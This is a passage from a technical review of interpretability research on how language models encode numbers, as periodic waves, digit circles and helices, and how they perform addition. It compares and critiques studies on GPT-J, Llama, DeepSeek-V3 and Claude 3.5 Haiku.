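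To test whether the pretrained model relied on these waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out of the scores that its attention and MLP layers give to each possible answer. Accuracy fell from 99.7 to 27.1 percent without the fast waves (periods of about ten or less), and to 5.9 percent without the slow ones. When the researchers removed only the fast waves in attention, the wrong answers were off by less than 6. When they removed only the slow waves in the MLPs, the wrong answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but still had the right last digit. The model evidently needed the slow waves to get the answer's approximate size and the fast waves to get its last digit.

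In another experiment, the smaller GPT-2 reached only 54 percent accuracy when trained on addition from scratch. With pretrained number embeddings, kept fixed during training, it reached 100 percent in all five runs. This shows that pretrained embeddings help the model learn addition, but not whether their periodic features are responsible, since the embeddings also encode magnitude.

Fu and colleagues have since found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained system they examined. These systems include Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, as well as models with different designs, such as Mamba, and GloVe, a set of word embeddings from 2014. They also found the peaks without using a model, in a list of how often each number appears in the training text, which is a reason for caution when interpreting a peak.

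### The same peak with and without a readable digit

The power at period 10 measures how far apart the averages of ten groups lie: the numbers ending in 0, those ending in 1, and so on. Fu and colleagues proved this for any period *T* that divides *N*, the number of codes:

(1/*T*) Σ |μ_*r* − μ|² = Φ_*T* / *N*

Here μ_*r* is the average code of the numbers that leave remainder *r* after division by *T*, μ is the average of all codes, and Φ_*T* is the total power at period *T* and its harmonics. The formula leaves out how widely codes with the same remainder are scattered, so a linear probe can fail no matter how large Φ_*T* is.

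Fu and colleagues illustrate this with a code that has only one value per number:

*e*(*n*) = 5 × (last digit of *n*) + *B* × (number of complete tens in *n*)

When *B* is 0.03, the number 3 has the code 15, 13 has 15.03, and 993 has 17.97. All numbers ending in 3 lie between 15 and 18, those ending in 4 start at 20, and a linear probe can easily sort numbers by their last digit. When *B* is 31, the number 3 still has the code 15, but 13 has 46 and 993 has 3,084. The numbers ending in 3 are now spread over the whole range, interspersed with numbers that have other endings, and the best linear probe identifies the last digit only about 11 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

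Yet the two codes have exactly the same power at period 10, because the complete tens shift all ten groups by the same average amount. The second code can also be written as 3.1*n* plus 1.9 times the last digit, which makes it a number line with a small ripple. The ripple produces the peak, but the line keeps the probe from recovering the digit.

Real networks can fail in the same way. Fu and colleagues trained a Transformer, the design behind most current language models, and an LSTM, an older design that reads text step by step, on the same 10 billion tokens. They then trained linear probes to read remainders from the number embeddings and scored them with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect probe:

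κ = 100 × (accuracy − 1/*T*) / (1 − 1/*T*)

For the Transformer, κ was 96 for odd versus even and 85 for the last digit, so the probe got about 87 percent of last digits right. The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the Transformer, but its κ was close to 0 for every remainder. Its number codes varied so much in other ways that the ten last-digit groups overlapped. When Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which pass each layer's input on alongside its output, κ for the LSTM's last digit rose to 39.

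So a Fourier spectrum needs a probe to back it up. For large pretrained models the probes do back it up, as these κ values for three of the eight models in the study show:

| Model | Remainder after 2 | after 3 | after 5 | after 7 | after 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 99 | −4 | 99 | −9 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100 | 100 | 100 | −10 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion) | 100 | 99 | 100 | 84 | 100 |

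A number's last digit determines its remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10, but not by 3 or 7. The remainders for 3 and 7 can be read only from some of the larger or newer models. DeepSeek-V3's embeddings, for example, contain the remainder after division by 7, which most people would have to calculate.

### Reading exact values from waves

Probes for remainders recover only part of a number's value. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, tried to recover the full value from the input embeddings of Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models. Each number has only one embedding, so the probes had to decode numbers that were not in their training data.

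The best probe learned to match each embedding to a row of a fixed table, in which each row lists the values of many sine and cosine waves for one number. In nearly all the models, it identified numbers it had not been trained on almost perfectly. It did better than a probe that used binary digits instead of waves, and much better than probes that predicted the number or its logarithm from a weighted sum. Its accuracy was zero on random vectors and on shuffled embeddings, so it had not simply memorised the numbers.

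Kadlčík and colleagues go too far in taking this to contradict the earlier finding that models encode numbers linearly, because they rounded each prediction to the nearest whole number and counted only exact matches. A probe that predicts 470 for 472 fails this test, although it has recovered the magnitude very well. The success of the wave table is also not evidence for periods 2, 5 and 10 in particular, since the table contains waves of many periods.

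OLMo 2 32B hardly showed the wave pattern and did poorly with the wave probe, yet it got only 0.05 percent of additions wrong, fewer than most of the other models. Accurate addition therefore doesn't require clean waves in the embeddings, though later layers may construct them. Clean waves in the embeddings may still help. In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread four numbers (0, 4, 977 and 999). When Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted those four embeddings to fit the pattern, the error rate on additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6 to 13.0 percent.

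To find out how similar the codes of different models are, several of the same researchers then compared the tables of similarities for eight models from these three families (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*). The tables agreed more closely for numbers than for 1,000 other tokens. All eight models also had the same 63 strongest waves, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers chose 63 as the largest number for which the agreement was perfect.

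Wave probes also worked beyond the embeddings. In ordinary text about subjects such as medicine and cooking, they identified the exact number with more than 90 percent accuracy in most layers. In Llama 1B, a probe trained on one layer usually worked on the others, except for the first and the last. Probes applied to the last token of a long number recovered the part immediately before it 99 percent of the time, but almost nothing from five tokens back.

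"Universal" is still a strong word for results from three families of mostly English-language models that all have a single token for every number from 0 to 999. Probes trained on ordinary text worked on bare arithmetic, but those trained on arithmetic did not transfer well to ordinary text. This is a reason for caution, since much of the evidence for periodic codes comes from prompts that contain only a sum.

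### Errors in digits instead of distances

If a model added numbers as magnitudes on a slightly noisy number line, most of its wrong answers would be off by 1 or 2. Zhou and colleagues found instead that 93 percent of GPT-J's addition errors were multiples of ten, as were 73 percent of Phi-2's, 87 percent of PaLM-2's, and all of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's. These are old models, and newer ones rarely get such sums wrong.

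Levy and Geva (2024) tested harder sums in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*. They gave 5,000 additions of seven numbers each to Llama 3 8B, and most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 percent of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last. GPT-4o made the same kind of error on longer sums.

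This pattern fits a code made of separate digits, but the method of adding could also produce it. A person who adds in columns and forgets a carry is also off by 10 or 100, whatever their mental number line looks like.

Levy and Geva's second test is closer to the human experiments. They asked Llama 3 8B which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differed in only one digit, such as 121 and 171. The average differences below follow from this design.

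| Digit that differs | Average difference | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Units | 3.7 | 6% |
| Tens | 37 | 3% |
| Hundreds | 367 | 8% |

The distance effect predicts the fewest errors for pairs that differ in the hundreds digit and by far the most for pairs that differ in the units digit. Instead, the model made slightly more errors on hundreds than on units. It was right 94 percent of the time on pairs such as 501 and 504, where a noisy number line with a human Weber fraction would give accuracy little better than chance. People also have to look at the digits for such a pair, so the model's accuracy on close numbers does not distinguish it from them. Its errors on hundreds do, because 121 and 721 should be easy to compare either by magnitude or by reading the digits from left to right. However, these results come from one model and one form of question, and models' answers to comparison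 questions can depend heavily on the wording.

### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva then looked for the digits in the hidden states of Llama 3 8B, which reads numbers up to 999 as single tokens, and Mistral 7B, which reads one digit at a time. For each digit they trained a circular probe, which maps the hidden state to a point on a circle:

circle(*t*) = [cos(2π*t*/10), sin(2π*t*/10)]

The digit *t* is then the angle of that point divided by 36°. On this circle, 9 is next to 0, and 1 and 9, the digits people find easiest to distinguish, are only two steps apart.

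They trained the probes on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on another 200. Averaged over all layers after the first few, the probes got every digit of a number right 91 percent of the time in Llama and 92 percent in Mistral. Probes for the digits in other bases usually got no more than 20 percent. Base 5 did better than most, probably because the last decimal digit determines the last digit in base 5. The decimal probes also worked to some extent on number words, which were not in the training data, with a best accuracy of 69 percent for "zero" to "fifty".

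A probe that placed all 2,000 numbers on a single circle identified less than 1 percent of them correctly. Levy and Geva conclude that models represent numbers by their digits and not by their value. But the two tests require very different precision. Digits are 36° apart on their circle, so a probe can be off by almost 18° and still identify the right one. Numbers on the large circle are only 0.18° apart, so the error has to stay below 0.09°. A probe that was typically off by 5° would identify nearly every digit but almost never the exact value, even though its estimate would be within about 28 of the number. The comparison with other bases is much fairer, and it does show that decimal digits are special.

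It is less certain that the digits lie on a circle, because a circular probe could also learn to map ten unrelated directions, one for each digit, onto a circle. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) provides some independent evidence for a circle. In that study, probes read the first digit of three-digit sums from the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B. In the last few layers, a circular probe was right about 92 percent of the time, as good as a small neural network with far more parameters. Predicting the digit directly with a weighted sum failed in every layer. That method should have had some success if the digits had ten unrelated directions, so its failure suggests an arrangement such as a circle, where no single direction runs from 0 to 9.

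The probes for tens and hundreds can't distinguish a true digit circle from a smooth wave. For tens, a digit circle puts 40 and 49 in the same place and 50 a full step away, while a smooth wave with a period of 100 puts 49 almost next to 50. Both can pass the tens probe, because a suitably rotated smooth wave is never more than 16.2° from the position of the correct tens digit, which is within the 18° limit. The difference matters for a comparison with people because only the digit circle has a jump at every new ten.

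### Turning a digit by half a circle

The model may not use a digit in its answer even if the digit can be read from its hidden state, so Levy and Geva tested the effect of changing the digit there. They gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "375 + 0 =", which it normally answers by repeating the number. At layer 3, they reversed the hidden state along the two directions that define one digit's circle. This moves the digit to the opposite side of the circle, which adds 5 to it and drops any carry. Reversing the tens digit of 375 should therefore change the answer to 325.

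The model gave the exact number intended for 15 percent of changes to the hundreds digit, 10 percent for tens, and 15 percent for units. In about half of cases it came close, for instance by changing the right digit but missing its new value by one. A similar change along a straight line gave the exact number less than 1 percent of the time.

That is far above chance, so the directions of the circle affect the answer. But at least 85 percent of the changes did not work as planned, and the researchers had to scale the change by a factor of 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. They suggest that the model may have other codes for the same number, or may have passed on some of the information before layer 3.

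Later attempts have had mixed results. *Arithmetic in the Wild* trained probes on sums in Llama 3.1 8B and recovered waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Shifting the hidden state along these waves changed the model's answers to sums and to questions such as which month is four months after March. Probes trained only on sums would be unlikely to work on such questions unless the model used those waves. However, these shifts also had to be amplified tenfold.

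*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) looked at counts in five newer models, including gemma-4-26b and qwen3.6-35b. In the early layers, probes often mistook the last digit for a neighbouring one, as they would on a smooth number line. They read the digit more accurately in the second half of the network, getting it right 61 to 85 percent of the time in three models and 33 to 42 percent in the two gpt-oss models. But with one exception, in gemma-4-26b, changing the periodic and digit features did not change the answer as it should have if the model relied on them.

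A circle that seems to encode a digit may instead encode a related quantity. In 23 × 17 = 391, the final 1 comes from 3 × 7 = 21, so a code for 21 already contains that digit. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, checked for this in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia-6.9B. They fitted shapes such as lines and circles to the hidden state just before the answer to two-digit additions and multiplications, then removed everything linked to related quantities. They attributed a shape to the property being tested only if the evidence for that shape became stronger after the removal.

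Only 19 percent of the 1,330 cases met this condition. Just 46 passed all four tests: the property was readable, it had a definite shape, the shape was its own, and the answer depended on it. The rule is strict because it counts a shape as inherited even if the removal leaves it unchanged. Inherited shapes also influenced the answer about as often as the others. The result therefore casts more doubt on the labels researchers give to circles than on whether models use them.

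Kumar and colleagues also found that where the evidence clearly favoured one shape, it was always either a torus, which combines two circles with different periods, or a ribbon, which is a helix whose radius changes with the number, and never a plain circle.

### When 40 is closer to 50 than to 45

A code that combines magnitude with a circle can be very unlike a number line. Suppose a model encodes the number *n* with three values:

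(*kn*, *r* cos(2π*n*/10), *r* sin(2π*n*/10))

The first value is an evenly spaced line with steps of size *k*, and the other two form a circle with radius *r* and a period of ten. Take two numbers that are *d* apart. Along the line, they differ by *kd*. On the circle, the angle between them is 2π*d*/10, and the straight line joining two points at that angle has the length 2*r* sin(π*d*/10), ignoring the sign. The two parts are at right angles, so Pythagoras gives the total distance:

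distance = √(*k*²*d*² + 4*r*² sin²(π*d*/10))

With *k* = 0.1 and *r* = 1, this gives:

| Pair | Difference | Distance on the line alone | Distance on line and circle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 and 41 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 40 and 43 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| 40 and 45 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 40 and 48 | 8 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 40 and 50 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 40 and 60 | 20 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

In this code, 40 is closer to 50 than to 45, and even 60 is slightly closer to 40 than 45 is. If similar codes make a comparison harder, that reverses the distance effect. This happens because the circle is strong compared with the line. The distances for *d* = 5 and *d* = 10 are equal when 75*k*² = 4*r*², so 50 is closer than 45 when *k* is less than about 0.23*r*. The distance from 40 grows at every step, though still unevenly, only when *k* is more than about 0.29*r*.

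Such a circle would also show up among single digits, since it places 1 closer to 9 than to 6. Hu and colleagues found nearly perfect distance effects for 1 to 9 in BERT and Qwen2.5-Math, so a circle this strong is unlikely in the states they tested.

The reversal concerns whole hidden states. A model that compares numbers using only the line, not the circle, would still compare 40 and 50 more easily than 40 and 45. Whether a periodic code makes a model's behaviour less human-like thus depends on which part of the code the model uses for the task. Some developers deliberately supply both parts. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes an encoder that gives a language model the logarithm of the number together with waves whose periods are powers of ten.

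### Numbers that hide the circle

With circles of periods 2, 5 and 10, each adds its own term under the square root:

distance² = *k*²*d*² + 4*r*₂² sin²(π*d*/2) + 4*r*₅² sin²(π*d*/5) + 4*r*₁₀² sin²(π*d*/10)

If both numbers are multiples of ten, so is *d*, and all three sines are zero. Only the line's contribution then remains, however large the circles are. This also holds if the line is logarithmic.

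This matters for the strongest evidence of logarithmic spacing, the study in which Cacioli fitted the distances between 26 numbers. Sixteen of them were multiples of ten, and the circles add nothing to the distances in the 120 pairs, out of 325, that these form with each other. Another 144 pairs consist of a single digit and a multiple of ten. For any one digit, the circles add the same amount to the squared distance whichever multiple it is paired with, so on the circles 3 is equally far from 20 and 700. The circles' contribution could vary freely only in the remaining 61 pairs, which either consist of two single digits or include 15.

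Cacioli planned to check separately for periodic patterns only if the smooth formulas explained less than 20 percent of the variation in most of the chosen layers. The worst fit in the two main models explained 68 percent, so Cacioli did not run the check. Cacioli reports no evidence of a periodic code beyond what the smooth formulas explain. But a good fit to these numbers is weak evidence against circles, because circles are so hard to detect with them.

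The logarithmic line and the digit circles can therefore both be real. Tests with widely spaced round numbers reveal the large-scale spacing, while tests with consecutive numbers reveal the repeating patterns. To find out which dominates, researchers would need to measure both in the same layer of the same model, for instance with every number from 40 to 60. On a logarithmic line, the distance between the representations of 40 and each later number should grow steadily up to 60, whereas with a strong circle it should peak near 45 and fall towards 50.

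## Finding what models use when they add

A number line or digit circle matters to a calculation only if changing it changes the answer. When Cacioli shifted hidden states along a magnitude direction, comparisons changed only a little. Experiments on addition have given clearer results. This work began with networks far smaller than a language model, where researchers could follow almost every step of the calculation.

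### Adding angles in small networks

These networks learned modular addition, in which sums start again from zero at a fixed number, as hours do at 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network on addition that starts again at 113. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol without digits, so the input didn't show which numbers were large or close together. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised these and failed on the rest, and it answered new pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

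By then it was adding with the help of five circles. On each circle, the number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, where *w* is 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number that differs from circle to circle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. The network holds the sine and cosine of each angle, not the angle itself, and two formulas from school trigonometry combine them:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

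sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

Each possible answer *c* then gets a score, which adds up one cosine from each circle:

score(*c*) = Σ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero, so the correct answer scores 5 if all five circles count equally, and every other answer scores less. With only one circle, the correct answer would score barely higher than the points on either side, because the 113 points are only 3.2° apart and the cosine of 3.2° is 0.998. But each circle puts the numbers in a different order, so an answer that scores almost as high on one circle scores lower on the others.

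The network's performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed these five waves, and improved slightly when they removed all the others instead.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the Clock and found another. The Clock has to multiply sines and cosines, which attention makes possible. A network they trained with constant attention averaged the two points instead. On a clock face, 11 and 1, 10 and 2, and 8 and 4 all add up to 12, and the midpoint of each pair lies on the vertical line through 12 and 6. Pairs that add up to 1 have their midpoints on a line 15° further round. The lines for the twelve sums cut the face like a pizza, and the network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on.

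The Pizza method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 9 and 3 lies at the centre, where all the lines cross, and so does the midpoint of 8 and 2, although the sums are 12 and 10. The score for an answer is

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

and the first factor is zero for opposite numbers. This gave Zhong and colleagues a test, because the Clock's score for the correct answer does not depend on how far apart the two numbers are. In the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the Clock formula for about 75 percent. With one circle left, this network got 33 percent of sums right. With three it got 91 percent, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

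It is now doubtful that the Clock and the Pizza are separate methods. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the trained networks from the 2023 study, including one labelled a Clock. After attention, both kinds of network arranged the pairs of numbers in a filled disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle, as the Pizza does. The researchers conclude that the pure Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also argues for a single method, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, any whole number from 0 to 14, for example, can be identified from its remainders after division by 3 and 5.

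The circles in the network that added modulo 113 had periods between about 2.2 and 8.1, unrelated to ten. Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around at 113, but the last digit of a sum repeats every ten, so a language model could use angles to compute that digit.

### A helix in three language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for such angles in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 percent of them right, Pythia 77.2 percent and Llama 98.0 percent. The proposed code for a number *a* combines a line with four circles:

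helix(*a*) = *C* × [*a*, cos(2π*a*/2), sin(2π*a*/2), cos(2π*a*/5), sin(2π*a*/5), cos(2π*a*/10), sin(2π*a*/10), cos(2π*a*/100), sin(2π*a*/100)]

The bracket holds nine values, one for the line and two for each circle. The matrix *C*, which Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to the model's hidden states, turns these nine values into a full state with thousands of values. The periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out in GPT-J's Fourier spectrum, but the choice of 100 was partly an assumption. The spectrum had power at many long periods, and they picked 100 because it was strong and because our numerals are decimal.

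To test whether the models use this code, the researchers patched in states rebuilt from the helix alone. They compared these patches with patches of the whole original state and of three other reconstructions: the four circles without the line, the first nine principal components, and a smooth nine-term polynomial curve. The figures below give the rise in GPT-J's score for the correct answer at the layer where each patch worked best.

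| Task | Whole state | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Smooth curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| *a* divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of *a* after division by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
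| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix kept 86 percent of the effect of the whole state, the principal components 74 percent and the smooth curve 37 percent. The helix's lead over the principal components is impressive because no other nine straight directions capture more of the variation between the states. The helix evidently keeps what addition needs and not just what varies most. The smooth curve's poor result shows that a number line, however it is spaced, is not enough for GPT-J's addition.

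Two checks make it unlikely that the helix was just flexible enough to fit anything. It still outperformed the principal components on numbers that Kantamneni and Tegmark had left out of the fitting, and it had no effect when they fitted it to the numbers in shuffled order. Removing the helix from the state also harmed addition about as much as removing the whole state.

The helix did worse than the principal components on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving for *x*. GPT-J's states must therefore contain something about numbers that the helix leaves out and that these calculations use. On the division task, which depends mainly on how large the number is, the smooth curve did just as well as the helix.

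The circles without the line did almost as well as the whole helix, partly because each number from 0 to 99 already has its own place on the circle with period 100, so the line adds little to the description of a single number. The measure also misses what the line might add, because it records only how much the correct answer gains. A patch that raised 22 and 122 equally would do well when either was correct.

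### Working out 27 + 45

Each number from the helix has an angle on each circle, which is 360° times the number divided by the period. For 27 + 45, after subtracting full turns, the angles are:

| Period | Angle of 27 | Angle of 45 | Angle of the sum | What it says about the sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | It is even |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | It ends in 2 or 7 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | It ends in 2 |
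| 100 | 97.2° | 162° | 259.2° | It is 72, if below 100 |

The circle with period 100 would be enough by itself if its angles were perfectly accurate, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it. If the other circles fix the last digit, the angle on this one can be much less accurate. When the last digit is 2, for example, the candidates are 62, 72, 82 and so on, which are 36° apart, so the angle can be off by almost 18°, as on a digit circle.

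The scoring formula from the small networks shows which wrong answers come closest. If the four circles count equally, these are the scores for some possible answers to 27 + 45:

| Answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 72 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 73 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 77 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 82 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
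| 172 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

When the correct answer is 72, the closest competing answers below 100 are 82 and 62, not 71 and 73. This matches GPT-J's mistakes. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7 percent were exactly 10 too low and 27.9 percent exactly 10 too high.

A forgotten carry would also give 62, so Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether GPT-J forgets to carry. If it did, answers that were 10 too low should be especially common when the last digits add up to ten or more, since only then is there anything to carry. They were not significantly more common in those cases. The errors more likely come from the last step, where the scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of ten. The scores also tend to be lower for larger answers, which would explain why 10 too low is more common than 10 too high.

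The answers 72 and 172 tie because all four circles repeat after 100. This becomes a problem when a sum passes 99. In 77 + 45, the circle with period 100 gives 277.2° + 162° = 439.2°, which is 79.2° after a full turn, the angle of 22. The other circles can't separate 22 from 122 either. The line can, because 77 and 45 add up to 122 along it, and even an error of almost 50 leaves the result closer to 122 than to 22. The line may not do this alone, because many of GPT-J's neurons raise and lower the scores of answers in a cycle that repeats every 200, and 22 and 122 are on opposite sides of a circle with that period.

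Adding along a line alone is too imprecise to explain GPT-J's accuracy. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to the model's states for 0 to 99, with an R² of 0.997, and tried adding on it. For sums below 100, fewer than 20 percent came out right, compared with more than 80 percent for GPT-J itself. An R² of 0.997 leaves a typical error of about 1.6 for each number and about 2.2 for the sum of two. If the errors follow a bell curve, the sum lands within half a unit of the right answer only about 18 percent of the time. But if circles supply the exact last digit, the line only has to be within 5 of the answer, which happens about 97 percent of the time.

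### From layer to layer

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe four steps GPT-J uses to add. The model first encodes each number as a helix at that number's token. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token of the question. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers.

Patching supports this division of labour. Of GPT-J's 448 attention heads, 20 produced about 84 percent of the heads' combined effect. Eleven of these copied the helices of the two numbers, five helped produce the answer from the sum, and four did some of both. Eleven of the 28 MLPs produced 95 percent of the MLPs' combined effect. In some layers, the helix for the sum, which uses only nine values, described the states at the last token better than 27 principal components did.

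Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs build the sum with the trigonometric formulas, but they could not isolate this calculation, which is the most important step. They show that the model starts with two helices and ends with a third. This is good evidence that the model adds angles, but not that it multiplies sines and cosines as a Clock would. Given the doubts about whether even the small networks contain a Clock, calling the model's method a Clock goes beyond what the experiments show.

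The evidence is also weaker for Llama 3.1-8B, where the helix for the sum explained less of the effect at the last token. Kantamneni and Tegmark think that language models probably combine several methods, and that Llama probably uses some that GPT-J doesn't. In Llama's MLPs, unlike in GPT-J's, each neuron multiplies two separate readings of the hidden state.

### Twenty-eight neurons in Llama

*Arithmetic in the Wild* examined these neurons directly in the same Llama model. The model combines the two numbers mostly in layer 18, and there mostly with 28 neurons, or 0.2 percent of that layer's MLP. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent. Setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero cut it only to 86 percent, and the added errors were mainly on sums of two large numbers.

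The neurons form separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron pushes the hidden state in a fixed direction on the circle for its period, with a strength that depends on the two numbers being added. Within each group, the pushes add up to an arrow that points at the angle of the two numbers' sum. When the researchers set the two neurons with period 2 to zero, probability moved from the correct answer to neighbours of the opposite parity. This fits the score table, where removing period 2 shrinks the gap between the scores for 72 and 73 from 2.88 to 0.88.

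The extra periods of 20 and 50 should also make mistakes of exactly 10 less likely. On a circle with period 20, 72 and 82 are on opposite sides. If all six circles count equally, the gap between 72's score and the highest score of any other number below 100 grows from 0.19 to 2.5.

Llama's neurons could in principle do the multiplication that the Clock needs. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons took one reading from the first quantity and one from the second, then multiplied the two readings. In plain sums, however, both readings in every neuron already mixed the two numbers, so the exact method is still unknown there too.

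Llama uses the same neurons for dates and times. Asked which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. It does this instead of going round a circle of twelve months. The researchers showed this by patching states between tasks. With a state from 6 + 8, the model answered a question about months with "February". With a state from the question about August, it answered a sum with 14, or sometimes 114. The researchers suggest that the model does not need the hundreds when it works with months. Circles that repeat after 100 would not distinguish 14 from 114.

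Llama had often added correctly even when it named the wrong month. For questions such as "Which month is twenty months after October?", patching recovered the right sum (here, 30) in 63 percent of attempts. The model evidently failed to convert 30 into June.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, warns against calling this a single mechanism, since it has several parts that work together. That warning is fair and also applies to the Clock. The result also comes from only one model, with eight billion parameters, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* cautions that other models may work differently.

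### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules, rather than a proper algorithm or memorised answers. They studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, plus two models that Kantamneni and Tegmark also studied, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

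Llama 3 8B, for example, uses many neurons to compute 226 − 68 = 158. One becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of all the answers in that range. Others respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. No neuron singles out 158, but many of them each raise its score a little.

Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in each of the last 16 layers, or 1.5 percent, were enough for accurate arithmetic. They sorted 91 percent of these neurons by the type of rule they followed. When they switched off one type at a time, accuracy fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 points on problems that the rule should help with, and by less on other problems. Switching off neurons of several types whose rules applied to a particular problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons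 whose rules did not apply. The pattern held across model sizes.

When the model got a problem wrong, the neurons raised the correct answer's score a little less than when it got one right. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, so the errors did not come from a lack of rules. In Pythia, the rules were already the main source of correct answers at the earliest point in training when the model was good at arithmetic, so they did not replace an earlier method.

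Much of the conflict with the helix account is about the word "algorithm". A neuron that responds when a sum is even is one piece of a circle with period 2, and one that responds when the sum ends in 2 is a piece of a circle with period 10. The scores in the table for 27 + 45 are also a set of small, unordered contributions, none of which gives 72 by itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark mostly describe the states that neurons read from and write to, while Nikankin and colleagues describe the neurons. The 28 neurons in Llama connect the two descriptions because they respond periodically and write to circles with the same periods.

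The neuron for results between 150 and 180 is harder to reconcile with the helix. A wave with a period of 100 that peaks at 165 also peaks at 65, 265 and 365. Adding a line makes the peaks higher towards one end, but it can't leave only one in the middle. So if the neuron responds only to results between 150 and 180, the helix doesn't describe it. The studies may still not contradict each other, because they tested different ranges. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested sums up to 198, where a line and a wave could produce a single high peak, whereas Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 1,000.

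Sorting neurons by rule also involves some judgment. Nikankin and colleagues defined the types of rule by looking at neurons, and they counted a neuron as following a rule if its strongest responses overlapped enough with the problems the rule covers. Such a neuron may also respond to other things. They acknowledge that the categories that make sense to people may not be the ones the model uses.

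### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku gives a third description, which is compatible with the other two. The researchers trained a second network to break the model's activity into features, patterns that each respond to something recognisable. For 36 + 59, one path combines "about 36" with "about 60" to get about 92. The other combines the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a last digit of 5. Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

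The rough path can be wrong by almost 5 in either direction without changing the answer, because the other path supplies the last digit. GPT-J's line and circles split the task in the same way. Some of Haiku's features, such as the ones for the last digit, would also fit on circles, but others, such as a feature for answers that begin with 95, would not.

The researchers tested the paths by suppressing features. With "ends in 6" suppressed, the model answered 98. Only the last digit changed, as if the model had added 9 and 9. Suppressing the features for rough size disrupted that path but did not affect the last-digit path. The paths are not perfectly separate, however, because with "ends in 9" suppressed, the model answered 91 instead of a number ending in 2, as 6 + 6 would give.

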